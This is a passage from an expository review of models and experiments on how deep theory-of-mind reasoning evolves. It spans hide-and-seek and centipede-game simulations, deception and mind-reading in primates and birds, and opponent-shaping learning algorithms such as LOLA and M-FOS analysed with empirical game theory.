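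Two order-2 players also coordinate well, because they misjudge each other. Neither can imagine a partner as deep as itself, so one ends up treating its partner as order 0, while the partner treats it as order 1. They then behave like two players of different orders. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, two equally deep players almost always each conclude that the other is exactly one order lower.

Going beyond order 2 brings no further advantage in this game. Order 0 soon dies out, and order 1 settles at about one third of the population. Orders 3 and 4 disappear more slowly, leaving order 2 with the other two thirds. Orders 1 and 2 coexist because each does better when it is rare, as in the hawk-dove game. For both to earn the same at these shares, order 2's advantage over order 1 against an order 1 partner must be twice order 1's advantage over order 2 against an order 2 partner.

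Devaine and colleagues also mixed the two games. Once the share of coordination games passes a threshold, most of the population is below order 4. The threshold falls as pairs play more rounds, and with enough rounds most mixtures lead to orders 1 and 2. This implies that depth depends on how a species lives, a prediction that Devaine and others later tested on seven primate species.

"Cooperation" in this model means coordination between players who both want to meet. In a prisoner's dilemma, players of every order would defect, as Devaine and colleagues point out, so the result does not show that helping others at one's own expense limits depth.

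They then added two types that have no theory of mind:

- Nash players choose at random in the equilibrium proportions. They were not stable under any combination of game mixture and number of rounds, because the other types do better among themselves. In pure hide-and-seek, however, Nash players break even against everyone. Once only they and order-4 players remain, both earn zero, and their shares can change only by drift.
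- Reinforcement learners repeat whatever has paid off. They survived only when pairs played eight rounds or fewer, and then only as part of a mixed population.

Neither addition changed the amount of coordination needed to keep most of the population below order 4.

### Diminishing returns after the second order

Order 4 beat order 3 in hide-and-seek, but other simulations of pure competition show almost no benefit at that depth. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) matched players against opponents one order below them. The players again learned from repeated rounds, but they assumed that their opponents learned as fast as they did.

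One of the games was rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Ann and Bob have both mostly played paper so far:

- At order 0, Ann expects paper again and plays scissors.
- At order 1, she expects Bob to respond to her own habit with scissors, so she plays rock.
- At order 2, she expects Bob to foresee her scissors and play rock, so she plays paper.
- At order 3, she expects Bob to foresee her rock and play paper, so she plays scissors, exactly as she did at order 0.

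Ann does not know Bob's order, so she keeps track of how well each order's predictions have worked. Her confidence c in an order changes after each round according to her learning speed λ:

- c becomes (1 − λ)c + λ after a correct prediction
- c becomes (1 − λ)c after a wrong one

If a lower order of theory of mind made the same correct prediction, her confidence in the higher one stays the same. This makes her less likely to overestimate Bob.

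Order 1 usually beat order 0, and order 2 usually beat order 1. Order 3 beat order 2 only narrowly. Order 3's average score in rock-paper-scissors, where winning every round scores 1, exceeded 0.5 only against opponents who never learned. Whether order 4 beat order 3 depended mostly on which player learned faster.

Three options allow only three different predictions, which might have limited the deeper players. De Weerd and colleagues therefore tried a version with five options, each of which beats exactly one other, but order-3 players still had only a small advantage. Results were similar in a game where players bid numbered tokens over five rounds and could use each token only once.

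The reason seems to be that an order-2 opponent keeps changing its strategy, which makes it hard to predict. When orders 2 and 3 meet, both start out playing like order 0 and notice that first-order predictions work. Both move up to order 1, which makes second-order predictions work, so both move up to order 2. At that point none of the order-2 player's models fits, so it loses confidence in all of them and drifts back towards order 0. The order-3 player tries to exploit this by playing like order 1, which the order-2 player can recognise, and the cycle continues.

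These were contests between pairs, and no type spread or died out. The payoffs suggest that selection would strongly favour the first two orders, weakly favour the third and barely affect the fourth. It is unclear why the benefit of depth extended to higher orders in Devaine and colleagues' hide-and-seek. Their players estimated the opponent's learning speed and had 512 rounds to do it, compared with 20 in most of de Weerd and colleagues' contests, although extending the latter to 100 rounds made no qualitative difference.

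Diminishing returns also appeared when players traded with each other in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014). The value of theory of mind in trading also depends on novelty. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), two players compete to trade coloured chips with a third, and everyone needs particular colours to cross a board. If the board, chips and goals never change, theory of mind adds little, because an order-0 player can learn which offers the third player accepts. It helps more when the setup changes every round. This fits Robalino and Robson's theorem, although here the players' goals are visible to everyone.

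### How errors build up

The players in that negotiation game always do what they intend. Two evolutionary models of the centipede game instead assume that players can make a mistake at any step of reasoning. In the centipede game, two players take turns either taking most of a growing pot or passing. Depth now means the number of best responses a player works out, as in the level-k model.

The six-step version starts with a pot of 0.5, which doubles at every pass. Whoever takes gets 80% of it:

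| Step | Who decides | First player gets if the game ends here | Second player gets if the game ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Second player | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | First player | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Second player | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | First player | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | Second player | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| Nobody takes | – | 25.6 | 6.4 |

At step 6, the second player earns more by taking. The first player should therefore take at step 5, the second at step 4, and so on back to step 1. In experiments, people seldom take at step 1, and most games end between a third and two thirds of the way through.

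In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) start from level-0 players who aim for their own highest payoff and ignore what the other player might do. As first player they always pass, and as second player they take at step 6. A level-1 first player anticipates this and takes at step 5. A level-2 second player anticipates that and takes at step 4. Reaching the equilibrium in both roles requires five steps of reasoning.

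With errors, a level-k player's plan is:

σ(k) = σ(0) · M(ε)ᵏ

σ(0) is the level-0 plan, written as a list of probabilities for stopping at each point. M(ε) is a table giving the chance of each response to each expected move, and ε is the chance that a single step goes wrong. Every additional level multiplies by M again, so a wrong conclusion at one step becomes the starting point for the next. The chance of getting every step right falls quickly:

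| Steps of reasoning | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 81% |
| 2 | 88% | 66% |
| 3 | 83% | 53% |
| 4 | 78% | 43% |
| 5 | 73% | 35% |

Saponara and colleagues let players of every level compete, along with players who always take at the first opportunity. Among the reasoners, optimists erred only towards stopping later, pessimists only towards stopping earlier, and the rest in either direction. Players copied others who earned more, and a parameter set how strongly payoffs influenced the copying.

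Under strong selection, optimists at level 1 take over when ε is about 0.19. When ε is about 0.06, level 2 becomes the most common, with 60–68% of the population, while levels 1 and 3 have similar, smaller shares. Levels 4 and 5 gradually disappear in both cases, even though the model deducts nothing for reasoning. Players who take at once never become common.

The two error rates come from fitting the model to experiments, the higher one to Japanese data and the lower one to American data, and are not direct measurements of how often people reason wrongly. The fits also imply much weaker selection than the selection behind the figures above. At the fitted selection strengths, optimists at level 1 make up about 51% of the population for the Japanese data and 18% for the American data.

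### Optimists and players who do not reason

At the higher error rate, optimistic level-1 players can coexist with level-0 players. When ε is 0.186, the exact fitted value, the rules of the game give these average payoffs over the two roles:

| | Against an optimist | Against a non-reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist, level 1 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| Non-reasoner, level 0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |

Optimists do well against non-reasoners because they usually take one step before them. But optimists sometimes pass by mistake, and non-reasoners profit more from these mistakes. A non-reasoner who moves first always passes and gets a payoff of 25.6 whenever an optimist fails to take at step 6.

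Each type therefore does better when it is rare. The two types earn the same when optimists make up about 58% of the population, and Saponara and colleagues put the stable mix at 60% optimists and 40% non-reasoners. The same payoffs imply that optimists displace non-reasoners completely if the error ε is below about 0.14, and that non-reasoners displace optimists if it is above a third.

This 60–40 mix differs from the finding that level 1 takes over entirely under strong selection because the mix comes from the replicator equation, which allows types to coexist. The takeover result assumes that new types appear so rarely that one type has always replaced the other before the next arrives, which rules out a lasting mix.

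*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier model from the same group, in which players inherit both a level and a belief about when others will take. This model fits the four-step version of the American experiment best when ε is about 0.19. At that value, level 2 is the most common, whereas the later model favoured level 1. An error shifts a conclusion by only one step in the earlier model but can shift it further in the later one, so the same ε does not mean the same amount of error in both. This may explain why the two models favour different levels.

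Errors can also protect moderately deep players. Under strong selection, Lenaerts and colleagues find that the most successful type starts by assuming that nobody will ever take, then reasons three steps back from there. Such players tend to stop about halfway. Their main rivals are players who take immediately without reasoning, and the outcome depends on the error rate:

- With ε up to 0.06, the immediate takers always win.
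- Between 0.06 and 0.12, either type can win, but the immediate takers win from a wider range of starting shares.
- Above 0.12, the level-3 players win from a growing range of starting shares.

This result depends on players moving their planned stopping point forward only when doing so raises their payoff, and otherwise keeping their earlier plan. Under two other procedures that Lenaerts and colleagues tried, levels 0 and 1 fitted the data best, and strong selection led to players who took at once. The result also depends on the pot growing. When the pot stays the same size and only its division changes, most players do not reason at all and take early.

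### What players do before they reason

These models disagree about whether level 0 survives partly because they mean different things by it:

| Model | Behaviour at level or order 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Devaine and colleagues | Responds to the opponent's past choices | Dies out unless pairs meet only once |
| De Weerd and colleagues (2013) | Responds to the opponent's past choices | Usually loses to order 1 |
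| Lenaerts and colleagues | Takes at an inherited step | Survives, and is most common when the pot does not grow |
| Saponara and colleagues | Aims for its own highest payoff | Can hold 40% of the population |

An order-0 player in the first two models already chooses the best response to what the opponent has been doing. Someone who did the same in the 11–20 game would count as at least level 1. The finding that selection stops at order 2 in coordination games is therefore less similar than it looks to the finding that most people are at level 1 or 2 in one-shot games.

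Devaine and colleagues defend their choice of order-0 player by arguing against the alternatives. Players who ignored all feedback would do very badly in many situations. If order-0 players chose the equilibrium mix, every higher order would do so too, and depth would make no difference. Reinforcement learners behave so much like order-0 players that deeper players tend to confuse the two in competitive games, so using reinforcement learners as the starting point should change little.

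The centipede models show that a player who ignores feedback can still do well when the game never changes. In Saponara and colleagues' model, errors enter only through reasoning, so non-reasoners always carry out their plan perfectly, which may account for part of their success. In Devaine and colleagues' model, by contrast, players of every order make random errors when they choose, and deeper reasoning adds no more of them.

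In the model by Lenaerts and colleagues, selection acts on both the starting belief and the level of reasoning. A player who inherits the right stopping point does as well as one who reaches it by reasoning, like the lucky simple players in Stahl's model. Without errors, all levels are about equally common. Errors break this tie, because a player who needs three steps to reach a conclusion reaches it less reliably than one who starts there.

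## Manipulation and mind-reading in animals

An animal can respond correctly to a rival without any idea of what the rival thinks, so inherited behaviour can pass for reasoning in animals, as it does in the centipede models. *Animal signals* (Krebs and Dawkins, 1984) gives an account of how such responses evolve that applies whether or not the animal reasons about its rival's thoughts.

They described signals as the product of two roles that evolve together. A mind-reader uses small cues to predict what another animal will do next, and "mind-reading" here means only this prediction. A manipulator acts to make another animal do something that benefits the manipulator. The same animal can play both roles.

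A dog draws back its lips before it bites. Other dogs can avoid the bite if they notice this and back away. Once they do so reliably, a dog can scare rivals off food by drawing back its lips even when it doesn't intend to bite. Good mind-readers are open to manipulation because their attention gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system".

Suppose a dog loses food worth 1 if it backs away from a threat, and loses 4 if it is bitten. Backing away is worthwhile as long as more than a quarter of threats would lead to a bite if it stayed, so bluffs can make up almost three quarters of threats before rivals do better to ignore them. Above that proportion, selection favours dogs that wait for a clearer sign. Hurd describes this as growing "sales resistance", which evolves in step with the manipulators' increasingly exaggerated signals.

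### Belle and Rock

The psychologist Emil Menzel watched two chimpanzees go through such a contest in the early 1970s. Hopkins and Washburn (2012), in *Emil Wolfgang Menzel, Jr. (1929–2012)*, credit him with laying the foundation for later research on theory of mind, among other topics. Menzel showed a young female, Belle, where he had hidden food in a large enclosure, and then let her whole group in. A dominant male, Rock, took the food from her whenever he could. Over many trials, each adapted to the other:

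| Belle | Rock |
|---|---|
| Goes to the food and uncovers it | Kicks or bites her and takes it all |
| Sits on the food until he leaves | Pushes her aside and searches where she sat |
| Stops before she reaches the food | Searches a widening area around her |
| Sits farther away and moves only when he looks elsewhere | Looks away until she moves, then turns round |
| Leads him to a small extra piece, then runs to the main pile | Ignores the extra piece and keeps watching her |

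Each move is a good reply to the one before, as in the Machiavellian games that Mohlin based on Belle and Rock. But five rounds of countermoves do not require five nested beliefs, because Rock could have learned to search wherever Belle slowed down and changed that rule when it stopped working. Both animals also learned their moves within their own lifetimes, so the case shows how a contest can escalate but not that selection favours deeper reasoners.

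Such stories also depend on who tells them. Whiten and Byrne (1988), who collected reports of deception in primates, wrote that primates owed their reputation as deceivers largely to chimpanzees and the people who studied them. They noted that Menzel and some other researchers had little sympathy for behaviourist explanations, and granted that a sceptic might attribute the chimpanzees' reputation to that attitude. Later measurements supported part of the story. *Chimpanzee uses manipulative gaze cues to conceal and reveal information* reports that a subordinate chimpanzee avoided looking at valuable food and drew a dominant one towards a decoy.

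### Cheap signals and arms races

When Rock was absent, Belle led the others straight to the food, and nearly all of them got some. Everyone gained from following her, so she had no reason to hide where she was going and they had no reason to doubt her.

Krebs and Dawkins argued that when animals share interests in this way, receivers gain by responding and become alert to fainter signals, so signallers can save effort. They called these low-effort signals "conspiratorial whispers". When interests conflict, receivers become more resistant and signallers exaggerate more, each in response to the other, so signals take more effort.

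Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* tested this with simulations and confirmed only half of it. Signals became less costly as the two sides' interests agreed more clearly. But when interests conflicted, costly arms races did not start, and signalling evolved only if both sides gained from it. A receiver that loses by responding can stop, which ends the contest early.

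Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) object that models of signalling allow very few strategies and assume that animals know everything about their surroundings. They argue that under more realistic assumptions the equilibrium disappears and exploitative strategies dominate, so evolution is away from any stable end point much of the time. A receiver can learn to ignore one trick, but new tricks can keep the contest going, so novelty matters here much as it does in Robalino and Robson's model.

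Animals don't always seem to adapt to being deceived. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, filmed a free-ranging band with ten cameras at a feeding site. Some monkeys, mostly adult females, gained access to food by giving false alarms. The researchers found no direct evidence that the others took countermeasures, and the monkeys even responded to alarms more often when competition for food was high. The calculation for the dogs suggests one explanation. If a monkey loses a meal worth 1 by fleeing but would lose 1,000 by ignoring a real predator, it should respond even if only one alarm in 500 is real.

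### How far Machiavellian intelligence grows

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that the difficulties of living in a social group contributed greatly to the evolution of intelligence. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, stresses that success in a group requires balancing cooperation and competition, rather than the pure cunning that the name suggests.

Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, turned the competitive side into a model. Males compete for mates with strategies that they invent or learn from others. Genes control two traits: learning ability, a, which runs from 0 to 1, and capacity, c, which determines how many strategies a brain can hold. Both reduce the chance of surviving to adulthood:

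v = exp{−½[(a/2)² + (c/2cₘₐₓ)²]}

Here cₘₐₓ is the largest capacity the model allows. A male with both traits at their maximum has a 78% chance of survival, compared with 100% for a male with neither trait.

The chance of winning a contest depends only on the difference between the total value of the two males' strategies. With the standard settings, a male who knows one more average strategy than his otherwise equal rivals wins 56% of his contests and fathers about 48% more offspring than they do. This gain easily outweighs the drop in survival, but it disappears once his rivals learn the same strategy. If everyone knows the same 20 strategies, each male wins half his contests, as he would if nobody knew any, but fewer young survive.

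In the simulations, brains start growing only after a delay. A male with learning ability but no capacity, or capacity but no learning ability, loses fitness and gains nothing, so both traits stay near zero until they occur together by chance. This takes about 5,000 to 25,000 generations with realistic settings. Both traits then increase rapidly and reach substantial levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations.

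Gavrilets and Vose conclude that the costs of a large brain stop this growth, but their figures show this clearly only for learning ability. In one set of simulations, learning ability settled between 0.30 and 0.36, depending on how many mates the most successful males had. Average capacity reached 47.5 to 57 strategies out of a maximum of 64, so the model's limit may have kept it from rising further.

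Bigger brains also did not bring more sophisticated strategies. Complex strategies were more useful on average, but simple ones were easier to learn and spread faster, so average complexity fell. The model therefore favours knowing many tricks over reasoning deeply about others. It does not depend on the tricks being social, and *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* uses it to illustrate the broader hypothesis that any skill can drive brain growth if it is hard to learn and helps its owner reproduce.

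### Cooperation as a source of cunning

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) let brain structure evolve. Each of 50 simulated individuals had a small neural network that chose whether to cooperate, based on both players' payoffs in the previous round. Mutations could add nodes, up to ten for computing and ten for memory, but larger networks lowered fitness. The populations evolved for 50,000 generations in either the repeated prisoner's dilemma or the snowdrift game, in which a player does better to cooperate if the other defects.

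Selection for larger networks was strongest while cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single round. Telling cooperators from defectors is useful at such times, and it requires memory. Some networks cooperated until the other player had defected several times, while others cooperated at first, which encouraged the other player to cooperate, and then defected. Each new strategy created selection for strategies that could counter it.

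This arms race ran in cycles. Once cooperation was common, individuals that always cooperated did well with very small networks. Their spread allowed defectors to return, which restarted the cycle. McNally and colleagues measured how strongly selection favoured larger networks throughout these cycles, but did not identify a size at which growth would stop. Network size is only a rough guide to depth of reasoning, since a long memory need not involve any beliefs about the other player.

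Cooperation can select for deception more directly. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled three types in a repeated prisoner's dilemma:

- Conditional cooperators try to cooperate only with other cooperators, but they mistakenly help a known defector with probability s.
- Honest defectors always defect and make no attempt to hide it.
- Deceivers also always defect, but pay a cost d to hide it and fool a cooperator with probability q.

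Cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. In a population of cooperators, each earns b − c, and a rare deceiver does better if

b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c

With b = 1.5, c = 0.5, s = 0.2 and q = 0.8, individuals with a fixed ability to deceive can invade if the payoff penalty for deception is below 0.26. They then drive out the cooperators they exploit, so deception is no longer useful, and honest defectors, who avoid the penalty, replace them.

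Deceivers can persist if cooperators get better at spotting them as deceivers become more common. McNally and Jackson set q equal to the share of non-deceivers in the population. If d is 0.1, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers, and everyone earns 0.35, whereas cooperators would earn 1 on their own. The model assumes that detection improves automatically and without lowering cooperators' payoffs, and it includes no second level of deception or detection that could evolve in response.

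McNally and Jackson also compared reports of deception in 24 primate species. They scored each species' cooperation from 0 to 3 according to whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps to care for others' young. More cooperative species had more reports of deception, even after adjusting for research effort, shared ancestry and the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Neocortex size had no significant effect of its own. But almost all the reports were anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson regard the comparison as only initial support.

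### Jays and ravens that guard their food

Controlled experiments with birds began to replace such anecdotes in the early 2000s. Scrub jays hide food and steal what other jays have hidden. In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton let jays hide food either alone or in front of another jay, and later let them recover it in private. Jays that had stolen before moved much of the food to new places if another jay had watched them hide it, but jays that had never stolen hardly did so. Emery and Clayton suggested that the thieves used their own experience to predict what a watcher might do.

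Elske van der Vaart, Rineke Verbrugge and Charlotte Hemelrijk offered a simpler explanation in 2012. They simulated birds that hid more food when under stress, for example because a dominant bird was watching or they could not find their own food. The simulated birds reproduced the main results without attributing anything to other birds. The following year, James Thom and Clayton again found that real jays moved food that others had seen them hide, but found no evidence that stress made them hide more.

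In a 2016 experiment with ten ravens, Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues tried to remove all visible cues. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later they hid food while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven in that room. They guarded their food as they did when a rival was visible, but only if the peephole was open. They could not have been reacting to a rival's gaze, because there was no rival. In 2021, however, Piero Amodio and colleagues found little evidence that Eurasian jays, which belong to the same family as ravens, protect their food according to what another jay can see or wants.

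### Do chimpanzees know what others know?

Early laboratory tests of chimpanzees often gave negative results. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) explain that almost all of these tests required the chimpanzees to cooperate with a human, for instance by following a pointing gesture, whereas many promising reports from the wild involved competition with other animals.

Brian Hare and colleagues therefore made chimpanzees compete for food. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment* describes how they placed two pieces between a subordinate and a dominant, with a barrier hiding one piece from the dominant. Subordinates preferred the hidden piece, even before the dominant had started to move. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) then varied what the dominant had seen earlier. Subordinates took this into account in two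 experiments, but in a third they showed no consistent preference between food the dominant had seen being hidden and food it had not.

Daniel Povinelli and a colleague ran eight experiments to test other explanations of the food competition. Povinelli accepts that chimpanzees follow others' gaze accurately and respond suitably when a barrier blocks it. The dispute is over whether they understand seeing or have only learned rules about faces, barriers and food, such as avoiding any food that a dominant chimpanzee has looked at.

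*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a three-bucket game that tests this rule. Two chimpanzees see food go into one bucket, and only one of them sees food go into another. If the better informed chimpanzee chooses second, it should avoid the bucket that both know about, because that food has probably gone. If it chooses first, both pieces are still there. The better informed chimpanzees avoided the shared bucket when they chose second, whereas a simple rule of avoiding food that a rival saw being hidden would apply in either order. But Kaminski and colleagues also found that chimpanzees failed when the competitor had a false belief about where the food was, though six-year-old children succeeded.

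A defender of learned rules can always propose a more complicated rule. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk therefore suggested a test in which past observation of others would not help. As Karg (2015) describes it, an animal tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that differ from the outside only in the colour of their rims. One pair is opaque from the inside and the other transparent. The animal then begs for food from one of two people, each wearing one of the pairs. It has never seen how anyone behaves in the goggles, so it can only choose correctly by using its own experience to work out who can see.

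Fumihiro Kano and colleagues later combined this idea with a false-belief test. The original test, by Christopher Krupenye, Kano and others in 2016, measured where chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked while they watched films in which a person sees where something is hidden, leaves while it moves, and returns to look for it. Of the apes that looked at either hiding place as the person returned, 20 of 30 in one experiment and 17 of 22 in another looked first at the place where the person wrongly believed it was. Only the second result was statistically significant on its own.

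The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that the apes might have been responding to simpler features of the films, such as colours and movements. In the 2019 version by Kano and colleagues, the person stood behind a barrier while the object moved. Some of the apes had learned that the barrier was opaque, and others that they could see through it. Only the apes that had learned it was opaque looked where the person would wrongly search. Both groups saw the same film, so the difference is hard to explain by what was on the screen. But similar tests based on where people look have often failed to replicate in humans, so the evidence is still fragile. Even if apes do understand false beliefs, this only requires attributing a belief to someone else, not forming a belief about what someone else believes about them.

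### Testing depth in seven primate species

Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, used the hide-and-seek game from the 2014 simulations to look for deeper reasoning in 39 primates (lemurs, macaques, mangabeys, orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees). A familiar caregiver hid fruit in one hand, and the animal got the fruit if it picked that hand. A computer chose the caregiver's hand, either by following a random sequence that used one hand 65% of the time or by playing as an order-0 or order-1 player like those in the simulations.

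Each animal was due to play 12 sessions of 60 rounds. On average, the animals won against the biased sequence and lost to both computer players, which humans had beaten in an earlier experiment.

Devaine and colleagues compared the order of each animal's choices with the predictions of ten learning rules, because scores alone could not show how the animals were reasoning. They estimated the probability that each animal's rule involved some form of theory of mind. The average probability for a species ranged from 25% for mangabeys to 81% for chimpanzees. Across the seven species, it rose with brain volume (a correlation of 0.75) but was not significantly correlated with group size (−0.22).

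This counts against the simplest form of the Machiavellian hypothesis, in which larger groups directly select for deeper reasoning. Devaine and colleagues suggest that general brain capacity is the main constraint. But the evidence is thin. Brain volume was only a marginally better predictor than group size in a direct comparison (p = 0.07). The large-brained species were also exactly the great apes, which may differ from the other species in many ways. And group size is a poor measure of how much a species competes or coordinates, which is what mattered in the 2014 simulations.

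The most common rule among the apes was "influence learning", used by an estimated 50%. An influence learner tracks the other player's choices and adjusts for how its own choices will affect them, but it doesn't model the other's beliefs. In simulated competition, influence learners beat order-0 players and lose to order-1 players. The smaller-brained species mostly repeated whatever had brought them food. By the same method, an estimated 59% of human adults had behaved like order-2 players and 26% like order-1 players. Devaine and colleagues found no strong evidence of either in any other species.

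Some of this gap may come from the setting. The apes' choices fitted a cooperative version of influence learning, as if they thought the caregiver was trying to give them the fruit. This was a reasonable belief about someone who fed them every day, but it made them easy to exploit, and larger-brained species won less often.

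## Payoff tables for naive and learning-aware algorithms

Like the apes that used influence learning, learning-aware algorithms take into account how their own choices affect the other player. Whether such algorithms would spread depends on the payoff each algorithm gets against its own kind and against the others. The algorithms can therefore be treated as strategies in a larger game, as Mohlin did with reasoning levels. In this game, an algorithm's depth is its order of learning awareness.

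### The naive update and LOLA

Foerster and colleagues describe a player's behaviour in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with five numbers: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Call the two players' numbers θ₁ and θ₂, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the payoff that player 1 can expect. A naive learner repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest:

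θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here δ is the step size, and ∇₁ is the slope with respect to player 1's numbers.

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) is the order-1 method. It maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), the payoff after the other player has taken one naive step, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂). For small steps, the update is approximately

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The last term is a product of two factors. ∇₂V₁ is how much player 1 gains or loses when player 2's behaviour changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how player 1's behaviour alters the direction of player 2's next step. Their product is the direction in which player 1 should move to make player 2 learn something useful to player 1.

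This calculation requires the other player's payoffs and parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA agents that had to infer the parameters from past play. In a game where two players should each collect coins of their own colour, these agents picked the right colour about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for agents with full access.

Shaping can backfire when both players do it. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives a small example, which can be read as two factories on a lake producing amounts x and y. Each factory gains 2 per unit of its own output and loses (x + y)² to pollution, so the first earns 2x − (x + y)². Two naive factories stop adjusting their output when the total is 1. If they produce equal amounts, each then earns 0.

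Suppose the first factory switches to LOLA, with η at 0.1. One more unit of its output would lower the other's next step by 0.2, and each unit the other cuts is worth 2 to the first. This adds 0.4 to the slope, so the LOLA factory expands. A naive rival keeps cutting its output until it falls below zero, as if it were paying to clean up the lake. But if both factories use LOLA, each expands because it expects the other to cut back. Total output settles at 1.31, and each earns −0.41.

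### Anticipating an agent that anticipates

Willi and colleagues define every order by the same recursion, in which each agent anticipates the step of an agent one order lower. In terms of payoffs, it is

h₁⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂⁽ⁿ⁾)

Here h₁⁽ⁿ⁾ is the step that an order-n agent takes as player 1, and player 2's steps are defined the same way. The naive step is h⁽⁰⁾. Each player uses step size α and assumes the other does too. The slope includes the effect of θ₁ on player 2's step, so each additional order requires another round of derivatives.

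For the two factories with α at 0.1, the recursion gives these results when both use the same order and produce equal amounts:

| Order of both factories | Total output | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.31 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 1.12 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 1.19 | −0.23 |
| Limit of ever higher orders | 1.17 | −0.20 |

An order-2 factory expects an aggressive rival that won't cut back much, so it has less reason to expand than an order-1 factory. When two factories of different orders meet, the one that would settle at the larger total keeps expanding while the other keeps cutting back. Order 1 has the largest total in the table, so it profits at the expense of every other order, including the deeper ones.

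In the limit, each factory predicts the other's step correctly. Researchers had suspected that LOLA did badly in this game because it wrongly assumes a naive opponent. Willi and colleagues proved that correcting this assumption does not solve the problem, and in the table each factory still gets −0.20. *LOQA* (2024) briefly describes a different remedy, which blends LOLA with a more stable method called "look ahead".

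The limit exists only if the steps are small enough. With α at 1 and output starting at zero, the first steps of factories of orders 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 6, 14 and 30. Willi and colleagues found a similar problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With α at 0.03, every algorithm they tested learned to defect. With α at 1, the higher orders' updates diverged, although a neural network trained to find mutually consistent steps learned a noisy form of tit-for-tat. An algorithm's behaviour therefore depends on its step size as well as its order, so a type has to include both.

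### Learning to shape over many episodes

LOLA looks only one update ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, introduced a method called M-FOS that plans over a whole course of learning. It treats the opponent's learning process as a game of its own:

1. M-FOS chooses how to behave for one complete episode, such as one repeated prisoner's dilemma.
2. The opponent plays the episode and then updates its behaviour by its usual algorithm.
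3. M-FOS chooses its behaviour for the next episode in light of both players' latest behaviour.
4. After 100 episodes, M-FOS receives the total payoff as its score.

A general-purpose optimiser then adjusts the rule by which M-FOS makes these choices, and the process starts again with a fresh opponent. M-FOS can learn to give up some payoff early if this makes the opponent more profitable later. It learns this by trial and error, without using derivatives of the opponent's update.

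Two M-FOS agents that trained together from scratch would be two independent learners in this larger game, and the outcome would depend heavily on where they started. Lu and colleagues therefore trained M-FOS against only naive learners at first and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, an idea they took from the cognitive hierarchy. The payoffs when two M-FOS agents play each other thus depend partly on this training schedule.

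### From simulations to a payoff table

Nobody can work out from first principles what most pairs of learning algorithms will earn. Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses simulations instead. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace it to studies of automated trading around 2000. The strategies can be whole styles of play, as in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), or learning algorithms. For algorithms, the procedure is as follows:

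1. Choose the algorithms and fix their settings.
2. Let every pair learn together many times from random starting points, including each algorithm with a copy of itself. Four algorithms make ten pairings.
3. Average what each algorithm earns in each pairing, and enter the averages in a table.
4. Use the table in the replicator equation to see which algorithms spread.
5. Check whether sampling error could have changed the answer, and run more simulations if so.
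6. Add new algorithms and repeat, because an algorithm that is stable within the table may lose to one outside it.

The fourth step can reveal patterns that a ranking does not show. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, applied it to Go programs and found that two versions of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen, formed a cycle in which each program usually beat one of the other two and lost to the other. Under the replicator equation, their shares circle around a mix of all three.

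The fifth step matters because a table built from few runs can contain equilibria that do not exist in the real game. Wellman and colleagues show this with 100 randomly generated auction games. The tables had many false equilibria with 100 samples per combination of strategies, and these steadily disappeared as the number of samples rose to 1,000.

Tuyls and colleagues prove that if every payoff in the table is within ε of its true value, then no player at an equilibrium of the table could gain more than 2ε in the real game by switching. For K independent payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of runs needed per pairing to achieve this with probability 1 − δ is

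n = ln[2 / (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K))] / (2ε²)

The printed formula leaves out the first 2, but the worked figure of 886,000 samples for a poker game includes it. A table for two algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs, which lie between −3 and 0 in the version below. Estimating all four to within 0.05 with 95% confidence would take about 9,100 runs per pairing.

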